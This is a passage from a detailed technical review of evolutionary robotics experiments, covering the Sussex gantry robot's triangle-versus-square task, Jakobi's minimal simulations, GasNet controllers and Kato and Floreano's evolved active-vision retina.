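Real receptive fields complicate this because they are discs, and their signals change gradually as an edge passes through them. Suppose two discs 10 cm across are centred at the same two heights, one directly above the other, midway between the points where the triangle's edge crosses those heights. The lower disc is then about 71 per cent white and the upper one about 29 per cent, which gives readings of roughly 11 and 4. With discs 5 cm across, the readings would be about 13 and 2. An upright edge gives both discs the same reading, whatever their size. Smaller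 fields therefore separate the two kinds of edge more sharply, which is one reason for letting size evolve together with position.

The fields also sample fixed directions from the robot, so the points they sample on the wall get closer together as the robot approaches. A pair that samples heights 10 cm apart from a distance of 1 m will sample heights 5 cm apart from 50 cm. The robot also turns in steps of 3.75 degrees. At 1 m, each step moves its view about 6.6 cm along the wall, which is more than the 5.6 cm opening in the example. A robot that sampled only the example's two points could therefore turn past the triangle's edge without detecting it. Either the evolved fields must have been further apart than those points, or the robot must sometimes have missed the edge and detected it on a later turn.

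Harvey and colleagues also note that the robot's two bolts could hide part of a distant target. Each bolt covered 2 or 3 pixels, or about 2 to 3 degrees, which is a third to a half of the width of a target 2 m away. The researchers thought this might not matter much for experiments as crude as these.

They also conclude that evolving the visual morphology together with the network is effective. The triangle controller does depend on where its two fields are, but the group did not report evolving networks for the same task with the fields fixed, either on a regular grid or in positions chosen by hand. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that evolving the two together can work, but not how much it helped.

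### Differing accounts of the controller

Most readers will first come across the description by Husbands and colleagues, which is also the source of the phrase about the triangle's "sloping edge". They reduce the controller to a rule in which the robot rotates if fields 1 and 2 give the same signal and moves in a straight line if the signals differ.

The 1997 rule conflicts with the 1994 analysis in one case, when field 1 is bright and field 2 is dark. The signals then differ as much as they can, so the 1997 rule makes the robot drive forward, but in the 1994 analysis the link from unit 0 to unit 14 makes it turn. This matters for the rectangle because, in the example with offset points, only field 1 is on white for 2 cm as the pair leaves the rectangle. The robot turns past this second edge under the 1994 rule but would drive toward it under the 1997 rule.

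The 1994 version deserves more weight because it names the units and links responsible for each response, while the 1997 authors say that they are summarising "crudely". Three of them (Husbands, Harvey and Cliff) also wrote the earlier paper and refer readers to it for the details, so they were probably simplifying their analysis rather than revising it.

In the same year, Cliff and Noble mention networks with three receptive fields and call the task "a simple visual categorisation task". They don't mention that the analysed controller used only two of the fields. This detail was minor for their purposes, but a reader who relied on their sentence would wrongly think the controller used all three.

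Toshifumi Kato and Dario Floreano evolved a different kind of shape-discriminating vision system in Lausanne and compared their results with the Sussex robot's. Their summary of earlier work in *An Evolutionary Active-Vision System* reverses the Sussex task, describing a robot that navigates towards a rectangle and avoids a triangle. A few sentences later they correctly describe the fitness function, with the triangle as the goal, so the reversal looks like a slip.

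Their account of the mechanism is more useful. They describe two small fields on a diagonal line, whose differing activation makes the robot either rotate or move straight, and they stress that the signals keep changing as the camera sweeps across the scene. The diagonal layout fits the evidence that the robot could lock on to an upright edge. But like the 1997 summary, their account leaves out which field has to be brighter.

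The 1994 analysis explains each movement by the brightness of the two fields at the time, which changes as the camera sweeps. It does not require the robot to respond to the order in which the fields light up. A controller that depended on order would need some trace of the previous signal, so that the same view could lead to different movements depending on what came before. The Sussex networks could in principle hold such a trace, because their links had delays and their units could form loops. A test could stop the robot with field 2 on white and field 1 on dark, after it had reached that position from different directions, and check whether it always drove forward. The 1994 paper reports no such test.

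A fuller analysis may have addressed the question of timing. Husbands and colleagues direct readers to Phil Husbands's four-page conference paper from 1996, *Rectangles, Robots, Triangles and Transients*. Harvey and Husbands followed it with a longer treatment under almost the same title, in *Evolving minimal sensorimotor systems*, a 20-page article in the journal *Artificial Life and Robotics*. The University of Sussex lists the article in its online repository but does not make the text publicly available. A transient is a short-lived signal that occurs while a system changes from one state to another. The word appears in both titles, which suggests that the researchers came to see the passing response to an edge as important, and that the table of steady brightness values may be an incomplete account of the controller.

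### What the group tested afterwards

The controller had been selected using the four starting positions, so success from those positions could not show whether it relied on them. Harvey and colleagues started the robot from many other positions and directions near the far wall, and it behaved very similarly each time. Husbands and colleagues report that the controller also worked when the targets were in different positions relative to each other.

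The second test is more informative. A controller that steered by a patch of light on the wall, as some of the narrow-target controllers did, could pass from new starting points as long as the triangle stayed in the same place, but it would be much less likely to pass after the targets had moved. Together with the network analysis, the result of the second test is good evidence that the robot was responding to the paper targets themselves.

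Neither paper gives the number of test runs or the proportion that succeeded, though Nick Jakobi later reported reliability figures for his own controllers. The papers also don't report what happened with a larger, smaller or upside-down triangle, or with a tilted rectangle. The group had tested the narrow-target controller with smaller and differently shaped targets. Such tests would have been more informative for the triangle controller, because its behaviour depended on the shape of the edge.

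The published analysis also covers only one controller. The run produced several fit controllers, and Harvey and his co-authors studied the fittest. The others may have worked the same way, since the population was small and closely related, but a separate run could have reached a different solution, as the runs that produced C1 and C2 did.

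## Controllers evolved to work under changing light

The Sussex controllers depended heavily on the light in which they had evolved. Harvey and colleagues found that controllers that worked well by day did not work well at night under artificial light alone, and vice versa. This did not surprise them, because daylight barely changes in the three minutes it took to score a controller, so all of its trials, including the worst, took place in much the same light.

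The group responded by screening the gantry from most of the daylight, which steadied the light but did not make the controllers more tolerant of changes in it. Jakobi, who got the figure from Phil Husbands, reports that the triangle controllers were about 80 per cent reliable under a limited range of lighting. They failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds during the day, or if the overhead lights were not on in the right way.

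In the 1994 paper, the group said it planned to vary the light during each trial. It later hung a set of lamps, known at Sussex as the disco lights, above the gantry. Each lamp switched on and off at its own frequency. The previously successful controllers failed completely under these lights, and by 1997 the group had not evolved any controller on the real gantry that could cope with them.

Jakobi does not trace this failure through the networks, but the 1994 mechanism suggests a reason. The robot moved forward when one field was bright and the other dark. Under steady light, it was mainly the edge of a white target that produced this combination, but with lamps flashing overhead, a bare wall could produce it too.

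Jakobi's description of the 1994 targets does not match the original paper, which gives their height as 29.5 cm. He describes a near-square and an "equilateral" triangle, both 20 cm wide and 22.5 cm high, in an arena of 150 by 100 cm with walls 22.5 cm high. The original targets would have been taller than these walls. His triangle also cannot be equilateral, because an equilateral triangle 20 cm wide would be only 17.3 cm high. His measurements match the arena he simulated, so he was probably describing the gantry as it was in 1997. The sides of his triangle lean about 24 degrees from upright, compared with about 20 degrees in the original, so the two tasks were similar but not identical.

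### Choosing what a controller may rely on

Jakobi decided to use simulation to evolve a controller that could do the task with the disco lights on. This looked unpromising because an accurate simulation would have to reproduce the flickering brightness of every surface in the room. Any error could produce controllers that worked in the simulation but failed on the robot, a problem researchers call the reality gap.

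Jakobi got round this problem by observing that a simulation has to be accurate only in the respects that a controller uses. The programmer first chooses a small set of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the task. Jakobi calls this the base set. For the gantry it had two members: how the robot moves in response to motor signals, and how the brightness of a pixel aimed at a wall depends on whether it falls on white paper.

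A working simulation needs many other details, because the program must return some number even when a pixel points at the ceiling. These details are made up, and a controller that depended on them would probably fail in reality. The programmer therefore changes them at random between trials, by enough that no controller can consistently score well by using them. The programmer also varies the base set slightly, so that successful controllers have to tolerate errors in the model.

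For the visual part of the base set, Jakobi took each input from a single pixel instead of averaging over a circular patch as before. Brightness again ran from 0 to 15.

| Where the pixel points | Value it returns |
|---|---|
| The white triangle or square | 14 to 15 |
| A wall, outside both shapes | 0 to 13 |
| The floor or ceiling | 0 to 15 |

According to Jakobi, these ranges nearly always held under the disco lights. A controller can use them to tell white paper from wall, but not for anything else. The floor and ceiling are irrelevant to telling the targets apart, so he made their pixels uninformative instead of modelling them.

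The rule leaves open how the values arise within each range, and a controller might exploit that too. If every wall pixel always returned 7, for example, a controller could evolve that worked only with mid-grey walls. At the start of each trial the program therefore picked one of three methods:

- Each pixel had its own random value, which changed every two seconds on average.
- Each pixel had its own random value, which changed only when the robot turned.
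- All pixels within a range had the same random value, which stayed fixed for the whole trial.

When pixel values changed only as the robot turned, the simulated walls had bright and dark patches in fixed directions. These patches were much like the reflections that some of the narrow-target controllers had chased on the real gantry, but in each new trial they moved or disappeared.

### Why an incidental cue scores badly

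Each simulated controller had eight trials of up to 20 seconds. It started once from each of four positions with the triangle on the left, and once from each with the triangle on the right. Its score for a trial was

100 − d

where d is the final distance in centimetres from the centre of the robot to the centre of the triangle. The fitness was the average over the eight trials. Unlike the 1994 function, it included no separate penalty for approaching the other target.

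Suppose a robot that reaches the triangle finishes 15 cm from its centre and scores 85, while one that misses finishes 75 cm away and scores 25. A controller that always drives to the left-hand target will be right in four of the eight trials and average 55. One that steers by a bright patch of wall will reach the triangle only when the patch happens to lie in the right direction, and will average 40 if this happens twice. One that tells the shapes apart by their outlines will reach the triangle every time and average 85.

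Only the best 25 controllers in each population of 100 had offspring. A controller that used an incidental cue might still breed in the early generations, but it would drop out of the top 25 once more reliable ones appeared. Selection against such cues had been much weaker on the real gantry in 1994, because the targets stayed in place during a run and the light was roughly the same in all four trials.

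Jakobi stresses that the random changes must come between trials. Simply adding a lot of noise to everything is not enough, because a controller can evolve to rely on noise that is present in every trial. He reports that in earlier experiments controllers had evolved to use the extra noise in a simulation and then "failed miserably" on the real robot. The Sussex tracker had similarly come to depend on the noise from its disconnected touch input.

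### Bent shapes and a crooked mirror

The gantry was imprecise. Its mirror was slightly warped and did not sit at exactly 45 degrees, so objects changed shape and seemed to move upwards as the robot approached them. The frame slid along its rails instead of rolling, and slack drive belts could absorb a rapid series of commands. Jakobi varied the simulated optics and motors over ranges wide enough to include these faults, rather than measuring them in detail.

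In each trial the program tilted the whole view downwards by between 1 and 8 degrees and turned it sideways by up to 3 degrees. At 1 m, the range of tilts moves the point a pixel samples by about 12 cm, more than half the height of the wall, so no controller could rely on a pixel sampling a particular height. But the tilt was the same for every pixel in a trial, so the angles between pixels did not change and a controller could still compare one pixel with another.

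The program also shifted the corners of both shapes sideways by up to 5 cm. If the top and bottom corners of one side of the square moved 5 cm in opposite directions, that side leaned by 10 cm over its height of 22.5 cm, exactly as much as a side of the undistorted triangle. The triangle could also end up with one upright side. Such extreme cases would have been rare, but they meant that the slope of a single edge could not perfectly distinguish the shapes, even in the simulation. But the triangle always came to a point, and the top of the square was never less than 10 cm wide.

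If the conditions vary too much, reliable controllers will not evolve.

### Networks old and new

Jakobi first reprogrammed the 1994 networks, genetic algorithm and fitness function to make a direct comparison. Repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller, so he abandoned this approach. He took the failures to mean that networks of this type were "just not capable" of the robustness the simulation required.

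The 1994 units would have had difficulty telling the wall from white paper. A wall pixel at 12 or 13 would trigger a unit's veto, just as white paper would. After the unit halved its input, a wall at 13 and paper at 14 would differ by only about 0.03, while the unit's noise could shift either signal by 0.05. The network would have had to combine several units, or several readings over time, to tell them apart.

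However, Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998), in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, report that networks with the same kind of unit did evolve to do the task in a minimal simulation, after 6,000 or more generations. Each input came from a single pixel, and the networks could evolve any number of inputs. Jakobi does not say how long his failed runs lasted. They may have been too short, or some other part of the 1994 set-up may have caused them to fail.

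For his own successful runs, Jakobi used units with a simpler output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the strengths of their links, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The link strengths and thresholds could evolve. If a pixel's value goes straight into such a unit, a threshold of 0.9 puts the dividing line at a brightness of 13.5, between wall and paper. The unit would still make occasional mistakes, because the simulation also added noise of up to 1.2 to every brightness reading, but it received a new reading ten times a second.

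The genotype could also change length, because each offspring had a small chance of gaining or losing a gene. Each gene specified one unit, its links and possibly a pixel for it to read. Evolution could therefore change the number of visual inputs, which the experimenters had fixed at three in 1994.

The network that Jakobi tested came from a run of nearly 6,000 generations. It had 47 neurons and took input from 8 pixels, out of about 1,250 in the camera's image. The run took about 12 hours on a workstation. The same trials on the real gantry would have lasted

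6,000 × 100 × 8 × 20 = 96,000,000 seconds

or just over three years. That is about 4.8 million trials, compared with about 1,800 for the last stage of the 1994 experiment.

The size of the network is not entirely certain. In an earlier version of the paper, a technical report of March 1997, Jakobi gives identical test results but shows a network with seven neurons and three pixels. He does not explain the change, and the smaller diagram could show either the active part of the larger network or a different controller.

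### Two hundred trials under the disco lights

Jakobi loaded the network into the real gantry and ran 200 trials with all the disco lights on. The robot started from each of the four positions in turn. A trial succeeded if the robot finished in a zone extending about 10 cm to either side of the triangle and 15 cm out from the wall.

With the triangle on the right, the robot succeeded in 98 trials out of 100. In one of the two failures, Jakobi blocked the lights with his body while polishing the gantry's rails to stop the motors jamming. In the other, the robot drove into a wall for no obvious reason. Jakobi suggests that the cause was a freak burst of noise, or a mechanical or software fault.

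With the triangle on the left, the robot succeeded in 97 trials out of 100. All three failures began at the starting position furthest from the triangle. Each time, the robot turned past the triangle without fixing on it and had to go all the way round again. In two of these trials it then found the triangle and was heading for it when time ran out. In the third it missed the triangle twice. Jakobi thought the robot would almost certainly have arrived in all three cases given more time.

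The overall success rate was 97.5 per cent, and Jakobi describes no trial in which the robot chose the square. This is much better than the 80 per cent reported for the 1994 controllers, especially as those failed completely under the same lamps. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomising the conditions, because he had also changed the type of network, the inputs and the targets, and had run thousands of times as many trials. The 80 per cent figure comes from a personal communication and is reported without the number of trials.

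There is better evidence that the method itself works. In the same paper, Jakobi used it to evolve a controller for a small wheeled robot, the Khepera, which had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. He simulated two straight corridors rather than a T-junction, moved the robot from one to the other, and randomised the sensor readings from the part of the wall where the real maze has an opening. The controller made the correct turn in all 60 trials on the real robot. Husbands, Smith and colleagues evolved networks with simulated gases for the triangle task, and report in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that every controller that succeeded in their minimal simulation also worked on the gantry.

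### The cues that were left

Jakobi argues that minimal simulations force a controller to perform the "real" task. He mentions the famous story of a military neural network that was thought to have learnt to recognise tanks in photographs but had learnt to tell morning from afternoon, because all the pictures with tanks were taken in the morning. He writes that such a network could not evolve in a minimal simulation.

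This is true only if the programmer leaves out the time of day or varies it. A minimal simulation has an advantage over a set of photographs because it contains only what the programmer put there. But Jakobi says the hardest part of the method is spotting the made-up details that need to be randomised, because many are side effects of the programming. Features that the programmer regards as part of the task also stay the same, and a controller can rely on them without being able to do anything more general.

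In the gantry simulation, the triangle was always white, upright and on the same wall, and its size changed only as much as the shifted corners allowed. A controller could score well by responding to any pattern of white and dark that the triangle, but not the square, produced from the usual distances. It did not need to recognise a small triangle, an inverted one or a black one on a white wall, and Jakobi reports no tests with any of these.

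By 1998, Jakobi and colleagues had more than 50 controllers that could reach the triangle in at least 30 successive trials on the real robot, under flashing lights and with the targets in varying positions. The controllers used several types of network, but all of them relied on one or both of two closely related strategies, each using only two pixels. Some moved until one pixel gave a high signal and the other a lower one, which happened reliably only when the robot faced the triangle. Others used one pixel above the other. As the robot turned towards the triangle, the lower pixel reached white paper well before the upper one, but there was no such delay at the edge of the rectangle. Many of the controllers had a few extra inputs that helped them cope with the lights.

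Both strategies use the target's outline, so randomisation had removed the cues that depended on the room, as Jakobi wanted. But the strategies use only a small part of the outline. A white semicircle standing on its flat side, or a flight of white steps, would also appear in the lower pixel first and might well attract the same robots.

Jakobi acknowledges a drawback of the method. In a minimal simulation, evolution can use only what the programmer has chosen to model, whereas on the real gantry it could use anything in the room, including things no one had thought of. Evolution in simulation is therefore less likely to find a solution that surprises its designers.

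Jakobi's paper describes how the robot behaved, but not which pixels or connections in the 47-neuron network produced that behaviour. The robot began by turning in a tight clockwise circle. When the triangle came into view, it drove straight there, correcting its course on the way. When the square came into view, the robot turned faster until the square was out of sight. The faster turn means that the network responded to the square, and did not just keep searching until it found the triangle. The 1994 controller, by contrast, often started towards the rectangle before breaking off. The 1998 paper includes a network of the same type, possibly the same one, among those that compared two pixels, but it does not trace that network's wiring.

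## A controller that turned past the triangle and drove back

Jakobi's Sussex colleagues traced the wiring of some later networks evolved for the same task in the same minimal simulation, and one of these networks reached the triangle in a way few designers would have chosen. Smith, Husbands and O'Shea traced its workings unit by unit in *Temporally adaptive networks*, which the University of Sussex dates to May 2002. Smith, Husbands and colleagues published a revised version, *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity*, in *Adaptive Behavior* later that year.

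Husbands and colleagues had already described the controller briefly in 1998, with the same wiring and constants. It presumably passed the group's test of 30 successive trials on the real gantry, though they give no separate results for it. The detailed analysis and the later experiments with changed motor speeds used the simulation.

### Networks with gas

The controller was a GasNet, a network in which units can affect others they aren't linked to by releasing a simulated gas. The idea came from nitric oxide, a gas produced by some nerve cells that spreads through surrounding tissue and changes how other cells respond.

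At each time step, a unit calculates its output O from this equation:

O(t) = tanh[ K(t) × (S(t−1) + I(t)) + b ]

S is the sum of the signals arriving along links from other units or the unit itself, with inhibitory signals counted as negative. I is the unit's visual input, if it has one, and b is a fixed bias. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. K is the gain, which sets how strongly the unit responds to its inputs. At a gain of 4, a small change in input can swing the output from one extreme to the other. At a gain of 0, the inputs have no effect on the output, and a negative gain reverses their effect.

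The gas acts on K. There are two gases: gas 1 raises the gain of the units it reaches and gas 2 lowers it, along a scale of 13 values from −4 to 4. Each unit has a position on an imaginary flat surface, and its gas reaches only the units within a certain radius r. At a distance d inside that radius, the concentration is

C = e^(−(d/r)²) × T(t)

T climbs steadily from 0 to 1 while the unit releases gas, and falls back to 0 after it stops. The genotype determines how long this takes, from 1 to 11 time steps. It also determines which gas a unit releases, if any, and whether the unit's own output or gas from elsewhere triggers the release.

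GasNets interested the group because they evolved quickly. Husbands and colleagues compared them with the same networks with the gas switched off, doing ten runs of each kind under each of two schemes for encoding the links. Under one scheme, the networks took an average of 1,305 generations to succeed with gas and 3,305 without it. Under the other, they averaged 970 with gas and at least 5,340 without it, because the researchers stopped four of the runs at 10,000 generations. Statistical comparisons of the two kinds of network had not explained the difference, so Smith and colleagues examined how some successful controllers worked.

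### One run from start to finish

Only two of the controller's eight units, 6 and 7, receive light. Each takes the brightness of a single pixel and ignores any value below 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unit 6's pixel lies directly above unit 7's.

As in the earlier networks, each wheel has a forward and a back motor unit. In this controller both forward units are always on, so the robot steers entirely with the back units. When a back unit comes on, it cancels the forward unit and that wheel stops.

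At the start of a trial, the left back unit is on. The left wheel stands still while the right one drives, so the robot turns anticlockwise. It keeps turning if the square crosses its view. When the triangle crosses its view, the left back unit goes off and stays off, and both wheels drive forward.

The switch takes several time steps, and the robot's momentum carries it further round, so it sets off with the triangle to its right. But the right wheel pauses for one time step in every eight, which slowly bends the robot's path clockwise and brings it back to the triangle. Camera input after the switch has no effect on where the robot goes.

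### The switch

The left back unit, unit 3, stays on unless unit 7 inhibits it, so the switch depends on what turns unit 7 on and what keeps it on. In the dark, and with no gas nearby, unit 7 follows the equation

y(t) = tanh(2 × y(t−1) − 0.32)

where y is its output. Three values of y reproduce themselves from one step to the next: about −1.0, 0.3 and 0.9. The 2002 papers call all three stable, but the middle one is not, because small departures from it grow by a factor of about 1.8 at each step. It is a dividing line. If the output starts below it, it falls to −1.0, and if it starts above it, it rises to 0.9. Unit 7 begins a trial at 0 and therefore settles at −1.0. Bright light can push its output close to 1, and when the light has gone the output drops only to 0.9 and stays there. In effect, the unit remembers that it was once brightly lit.

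Unit 6 can prevent this. Both units release gas 2 when active, but unit 6's gas builds up faster and reaches further. The outcome depends on which of the two pixels meets white paper first.

| First pixel to meet white | What happens in the network | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Gas from unit 6 cuts unit 7's gain from 2 to −0.25, and unit 7 settles at −0.43 even in bright light | Keeps turning |
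| Both together | Unit 7 briefly inhibits the left back unit, then gas from unit 6 shuts unit 7 down | Keeps turning, after a slight slowing |
| Lower, by at least four time steps | Gas from unit 7 holds unit 6 down, and unit 7 stays on permanently | Drives forward for the rest of the trial |

Both pixels reach the square's upright side at about the same time, but the lower one reaches the triangle's sloping side first. The published analysis of the 1994 controller left open whether the order of events mattered. In this controller, the order determines what the robot does once both pixels are on white. The robot keeps turning if the upper pixel got there first or if they arrived together, and drives forward if the lower one was far enough ahead. A table matching each view to a movement could not describe this controller, because the same view leads to different movements.

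Simple geometry suggests that a rule based on timing would still work if the robot started nearer or further away. On a triangle like Jakobi's, the edge moves about 0.44 cm sideways for every centimetre of height. If the two pixels point 9 degrees apart, the lower one reaches the edge first, and the robot turns about 4 more degrees before the upper one does. This angle is roughly the same at any distance, provided both pixels cross the triangle, because moving further away increases the spacing between the points they sample on the wall and the distance they sweep per degree of turning in the same proportion.

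Turning speed matters much more. At 1 degree per time step, a 4-degree lead lasts exactly the four steps the switch needs. At 2 degrees per step it lasts only two, so the robot would turn past the triangle as if it were the square.

### The one-in-eight pulse

The pause in the right wheel comes from the right back unit, unit 2, which inhibits itself and also receives constant inhibition from unit 5. Its output is

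y(t) = tanh[ −K × (y(t−1) + 0.44) − 0.66 ]

where 0.44 is unit 5's output. (Both 2002 papers misprint the signs in one version of this equation, but their fuller equations and the 1998 account agree on this form.)

Unit 2's normal gain is 4. At this gain, an output of about −0.48 reproduces itself, but the balance is unstable. If a is the balance value, a small departure from it changes size at each step by a factor of

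K × (1 − a²) = 4 × (1 − 0.48²) ≈ 3.1

and also changes sign, because the unit inhibits itself. The output swings further and further to either side until it alternates between −1 and 1. When the gain is 0.25, the balance value is about −0.56 and the factor is 0.25 × (1 − 0.56²), or about 0.17. Departures then shrink almost to nothing within a step or two.

Without gas, the unit would be on every second step. But each time its output rises above 0.5, it releases gas 1, which causes unit 5 to release gas 2. Gas 2 cuts unit 2's gain to 0.25 for one step. Putting the published constants into the equation, with the gain lowered two steps after each pulse, gives the following cycle.

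| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Output | 0.62 | −1.00 | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.34 | −0.79 | 0.62 |

At step 2 the low gain leaves the output only about 0.001 away from the unstable balance point, and this difference takes six more steps to grow into another pulse. The output is above zero at steps 0 and 8 and below zero in between, so the right wheel stops once every eight steps.

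The rhythm is sensitive to small changes. In the same calculation, rounding unit 5's output from 0.446 to 0.44 makes unit 2 turn positive a step earlier, so a small mutation could change the pulse rate and the robot's path. If the robot's imaginary wheels were 15 cm apart, the width of its body, stopping the right wheel for one step in eight would make it drive in a circle of about 1.1 m radius. Stopping that wheel every second step, as the unit would without gas, would shrink the radius to about 22 cm, and in most trials the robot would never get near the triangle.

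Smith and colleagues describe the pulse as perfectly tuned to the speed of the robot and the sizes of the triangle and the arena. When they disabled the gas, both the switch and the pulse failed. They do not report trying a slightly faster or slower pulse, which would have tested the tuning more directly.

### A perfect score without looking

Each controller had 16 trials, with the targets and the robot starting in different places. Its score for a trial was the fraction of the starting distance to the triangle that it had covered by the end. In the 1998 version, a robot that came within 10 cm of the triangle at any time got the full score. The program sorted the trials from best to worst and gave them weights from 1 to 16, so the worst trial counted 16 times as much as the best. The group treated the task as solved when the best score in the population stayed at the maximum of 1.0 for thirty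 generations in a row.

A population could meet this demanding standard of reliability with a controller that stopped using its camera partway through every trial, because the score depended only on where the robot went. The targets never moved during a trial, so a robot that had found the triangle's direction once gained nothing by checking it again.

Watching the robot would not have made this obvious either, because a robot that turns a little too far and then curves back looks as if it has seen its mistake and is correcting it. This robot follows the same curve whatever is in front of it. If someone had taken the triangle down just after the switch, the robot would still have driven to where the triangle had been.

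This strategy becomes a handicap when the switch is wrong. Unlike the 1994 controller, which could break off a mistaken approach to the rectangle, the GasNet controller cannot break away from anything. Smith and colleagues worked out from the wiring which conditions should mislead it:

- A flash of light on part of the arena could reach the lower pixel alone for four steps and set the robot off towards nothing in particular.
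- Any bright shape with a suitably sloping edge would attract it.
- It would ignore a triangle whose sides were too steep to give the lower pixel its four-step lead.
- It would also ignore an upside-down triangle, since the upper pixel would meet white first.

They include right-angled triangles among the shapes the robot would ignore, but by their own analysis this should depend on which way round the triangle is. The robot always turns anticlockwise, so it meets the right-hand edge of a target first. It should turn past the triangle if that edge is upright and drive forward if it slopes. These are predictions from the wiring, and the papers report no trials with such shapes.

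The robot needed to get the direction right only once, and the four-step requirement also made a mistake less likely, because a brief flicker on the lower pixel did not last long enough to trigger the switch. This must have helped under lighting that changed at random.

Husbands and colleagues report that, unlike this controller, most of their successful GasNet controllers relied on vision all the way to the triangle. They chose this one partly because it showed how evolution can satisfy a fitness function in a way people do not expect. It therefore cannot show how often evolution produces controllers that stop using vision partway, but it does show that the group's test of success would not have distinguished them from controllers that keep using it.

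### Two controllers that timed the top of the target

Smith and colleagues also compared a GasNet controller with one that had evolved without gas. Both measured how long a point in the upper half of the view stayed bright as the robot turned past a target, which was a different strategy from the open-loop controller's. At a height of 15 cm, Jakobi's triangle is about 6.7 cm wide, while a 20 cm square is still 20 cm wide, so the square keeps the upper point bright about three times as long.

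A second set of visual inputs, which crossed each target slightly later, responded to any bright object and could start an approach. If the upper point had been bright for long enough, the timer blocked the approach and the robot turned past the target. Otherwise the robot drove towards it.

In the GasNet, light made two units release gas 1, which raised the gain of a third unit. If enough gas built up, that unit inhibited the right forward motor unit and the robot kept turning. The gas took time to clear, so the network kept a record of the bright period after the light had gone. A single number in each unit's part of the genotype determined how fast its gas built up and cleared.

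The network without gas used three units, one of them a motor unit, each linked to itself and to the other two. The group had one resting state in the dark and another in bright light, and moved slowly between them, taking about 10 time steps to reach the bright state and about 30 to return. These times depended on the combined effect of all the links, gains and biases. The researchers could describe this mechanism only in general terms, because every unit affected every other.

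These two controllers and the open-loop controller would all get the maximum score on a triangle and a square, but they should behave differently on other shapes. A narrow upright strip of white paper would keep the upper point bright only briefly, so the two timing controllers should approach it. Both of the open-loop controller's pixels would meet the edge of the strip at the same time, so that robot should turn past it. The training task included no shape that could reveal this difference.

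### What happened when the motors ran faster or slower

If gas made timing easier to adjust, GasNets should recover more quickly when something upset their timing. Smith and colleagues tested this by taking controllers that had scored perfectly, doubling the robot's motor speed or cutting it to a quarter, and letting the controllers evolve again.

They began with the two timing controllers and allowed mutations only in the parts of the genotype that specified the timer. They did 20 runs for each controller at each speed. They then repeated the test on a random sample of 20 controllers with gas and 20 without, evolving each one ten times at each speed. Each pair of figures in the table lists GasNets first and networks without gas second.

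| Controllers | Motor speed | Mean score before evolving again | Mean generations to recover | Median generations to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing pair | Double | 0.17 and 0.15 | 10 and 409 | 10 and 360 |
| Timing pair | Quarter | 0.36 and 0.21 | 30 and 591 | 19 and 608 |
| Sample of 40 | Double | 0.27 and 0.26 | 107 and 240 | 36 and 49 |
| Sample of 40 | Quarter | 0.35 and 0.29 | 108 and 116 | 13 and 21 |

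Before they evolved again, controllers that had earned perfect scores at the original speed did much worse at double speed. The average controller in the sample scored about 0.26, with or without gas. Under the weighting scheme, that is roughly what a robot would score if it reached the triangle in eight trials and made no progress in the other eight. The minimal simulation had varied the robot's momentum and added small errors to its wheel speeds, so the controllers could cope with a slightly faster or slower robot. But it had never doubled the speed, and most of the timing the controllers had evolved no longer worked.

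The GasNet in the timing pair recovered about 40 times as fast as its counterpart at double speed and about 20 times as fast at quarter speed. The advantage was much smaller in the larger sample. At double speed, GasNets took less than half as many generations on average, but the medians were closer, at 36 and 49. At quarter speed, the means were nearly the same and only the medians clearly favoured GasNets. Smith and colleagues accept that these results partly support the objection that the timing pair unfairly favoured GasNets, because gas is so well suited to that particular mechanism.

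Each figure for the larger sample combines 200 runs, ten from each of 20 controllers. Runs that start from the same network are likely to turn out similarly, so if the significance tests treated all 200 as independent, they overstated the strength of the evidence. Still, the difference was in the same direction in every comparison.

The May report adds a simpler experiment without a robot. Smith and colleagues evolved four-unit networks to produce a repeating rhythm, such as ten steps on followed by four steps off, and did 50 runs with gas and 50 without for each of four rhythms. For the ten-and-four rhythm, GasNets needed an average of 18,000 evaluations and networks without gas needed 36,000. The ratio was also close to two to one for the other rhythms. These results support the claim that gas makes timing easier to evolve, which is narrower than the claim that GasNets are better at telling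 shapes apart.

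## Later evolved robots with other kinds of eye

The triangle controllers described so far sampled a few directions fixed relative to the robot, and many relied on only two of them. Kato and Floreano's system in Lausanne instead used a small grid of nine cells that moved around a still picture. Evolution determined where the grid moved and how the network used the brightness values, but it could not add, remove or rearrange the cells.

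### A nine-cell retina

Each picture was 320 by 240 pixels and showed one black triangle or one black square on a white background. The shape was between 20 and 100 pixels high and could appear anywhere. The program added noise by flipping about one pixel in 200 between black and white.

The cells formed a three-by-three square, which the researchers called a retina. Each cell covered a square patch 5, 10 or 20 pixels wide, so the retina was at most 60 pixels wide, except for the first look at each picture, when it expanded to 240. A cell passed on either the average brightness of its patch or the brightness of the patch's top left pixel.

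The cells fed directly into six output units, along with a signal that came on when the retina reached the picture's border. Two outputs set the direction and distance of the next move, one set the size of the patches, and one switched between averaging and single pixels. The last two stood for "triangle" and "square", and the more active one counted as the answer. The outputs also received their own previous values, which gave the network a short memory. Evolution could change only the strengths of the 102 connections, which were encoded in 510 bits of genotype.

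The gantry robot chose a shape by driving to it, but this system had to classify the shape at every step. Each controller saw ten triangles and ten squares for 50 steps each, and its fitness was the fraction of its 1,000 answers that were correct. A controller that always answered "triangle" would score 0.5.

In five runs, the best controllers' scores levelled off at about 0.8 after 150 generations. A perfect score was impossible because the first answers came before the retina had found the shape. The evolved controllers gave the same first answer for every picture and changed it later if necessary. If a controller began with "triangle" and was always right about triangles, a score of 0.8 would mean it took about 20 steps on average to change its answer when shown a square.

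Marocco and Floreano, in *Active Vision and Feature Selection in Evolutionary Behavioral Systems*, report that the best controllers identified every shape correctly apart from these early answers, but they don't say how many pictures they tested them on. According to Kato and Floreano, some controllers could not always move the retina straight to the shape, and instead swept it across the picture in a fixed pattern likely to meet the shape.

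### Whether one edge was enough

Once the retina reached a shape, it usually slid back and forth along one of the sides. If the side was upright, the controller classified the shape as a square, and otherwise as a triangle. In one example, the retina moved down to a square, and the classification changed from "triangle" to "square" as the retina slid along the left edge. The retina then moved to the other three sides, and the classification stayed the same.

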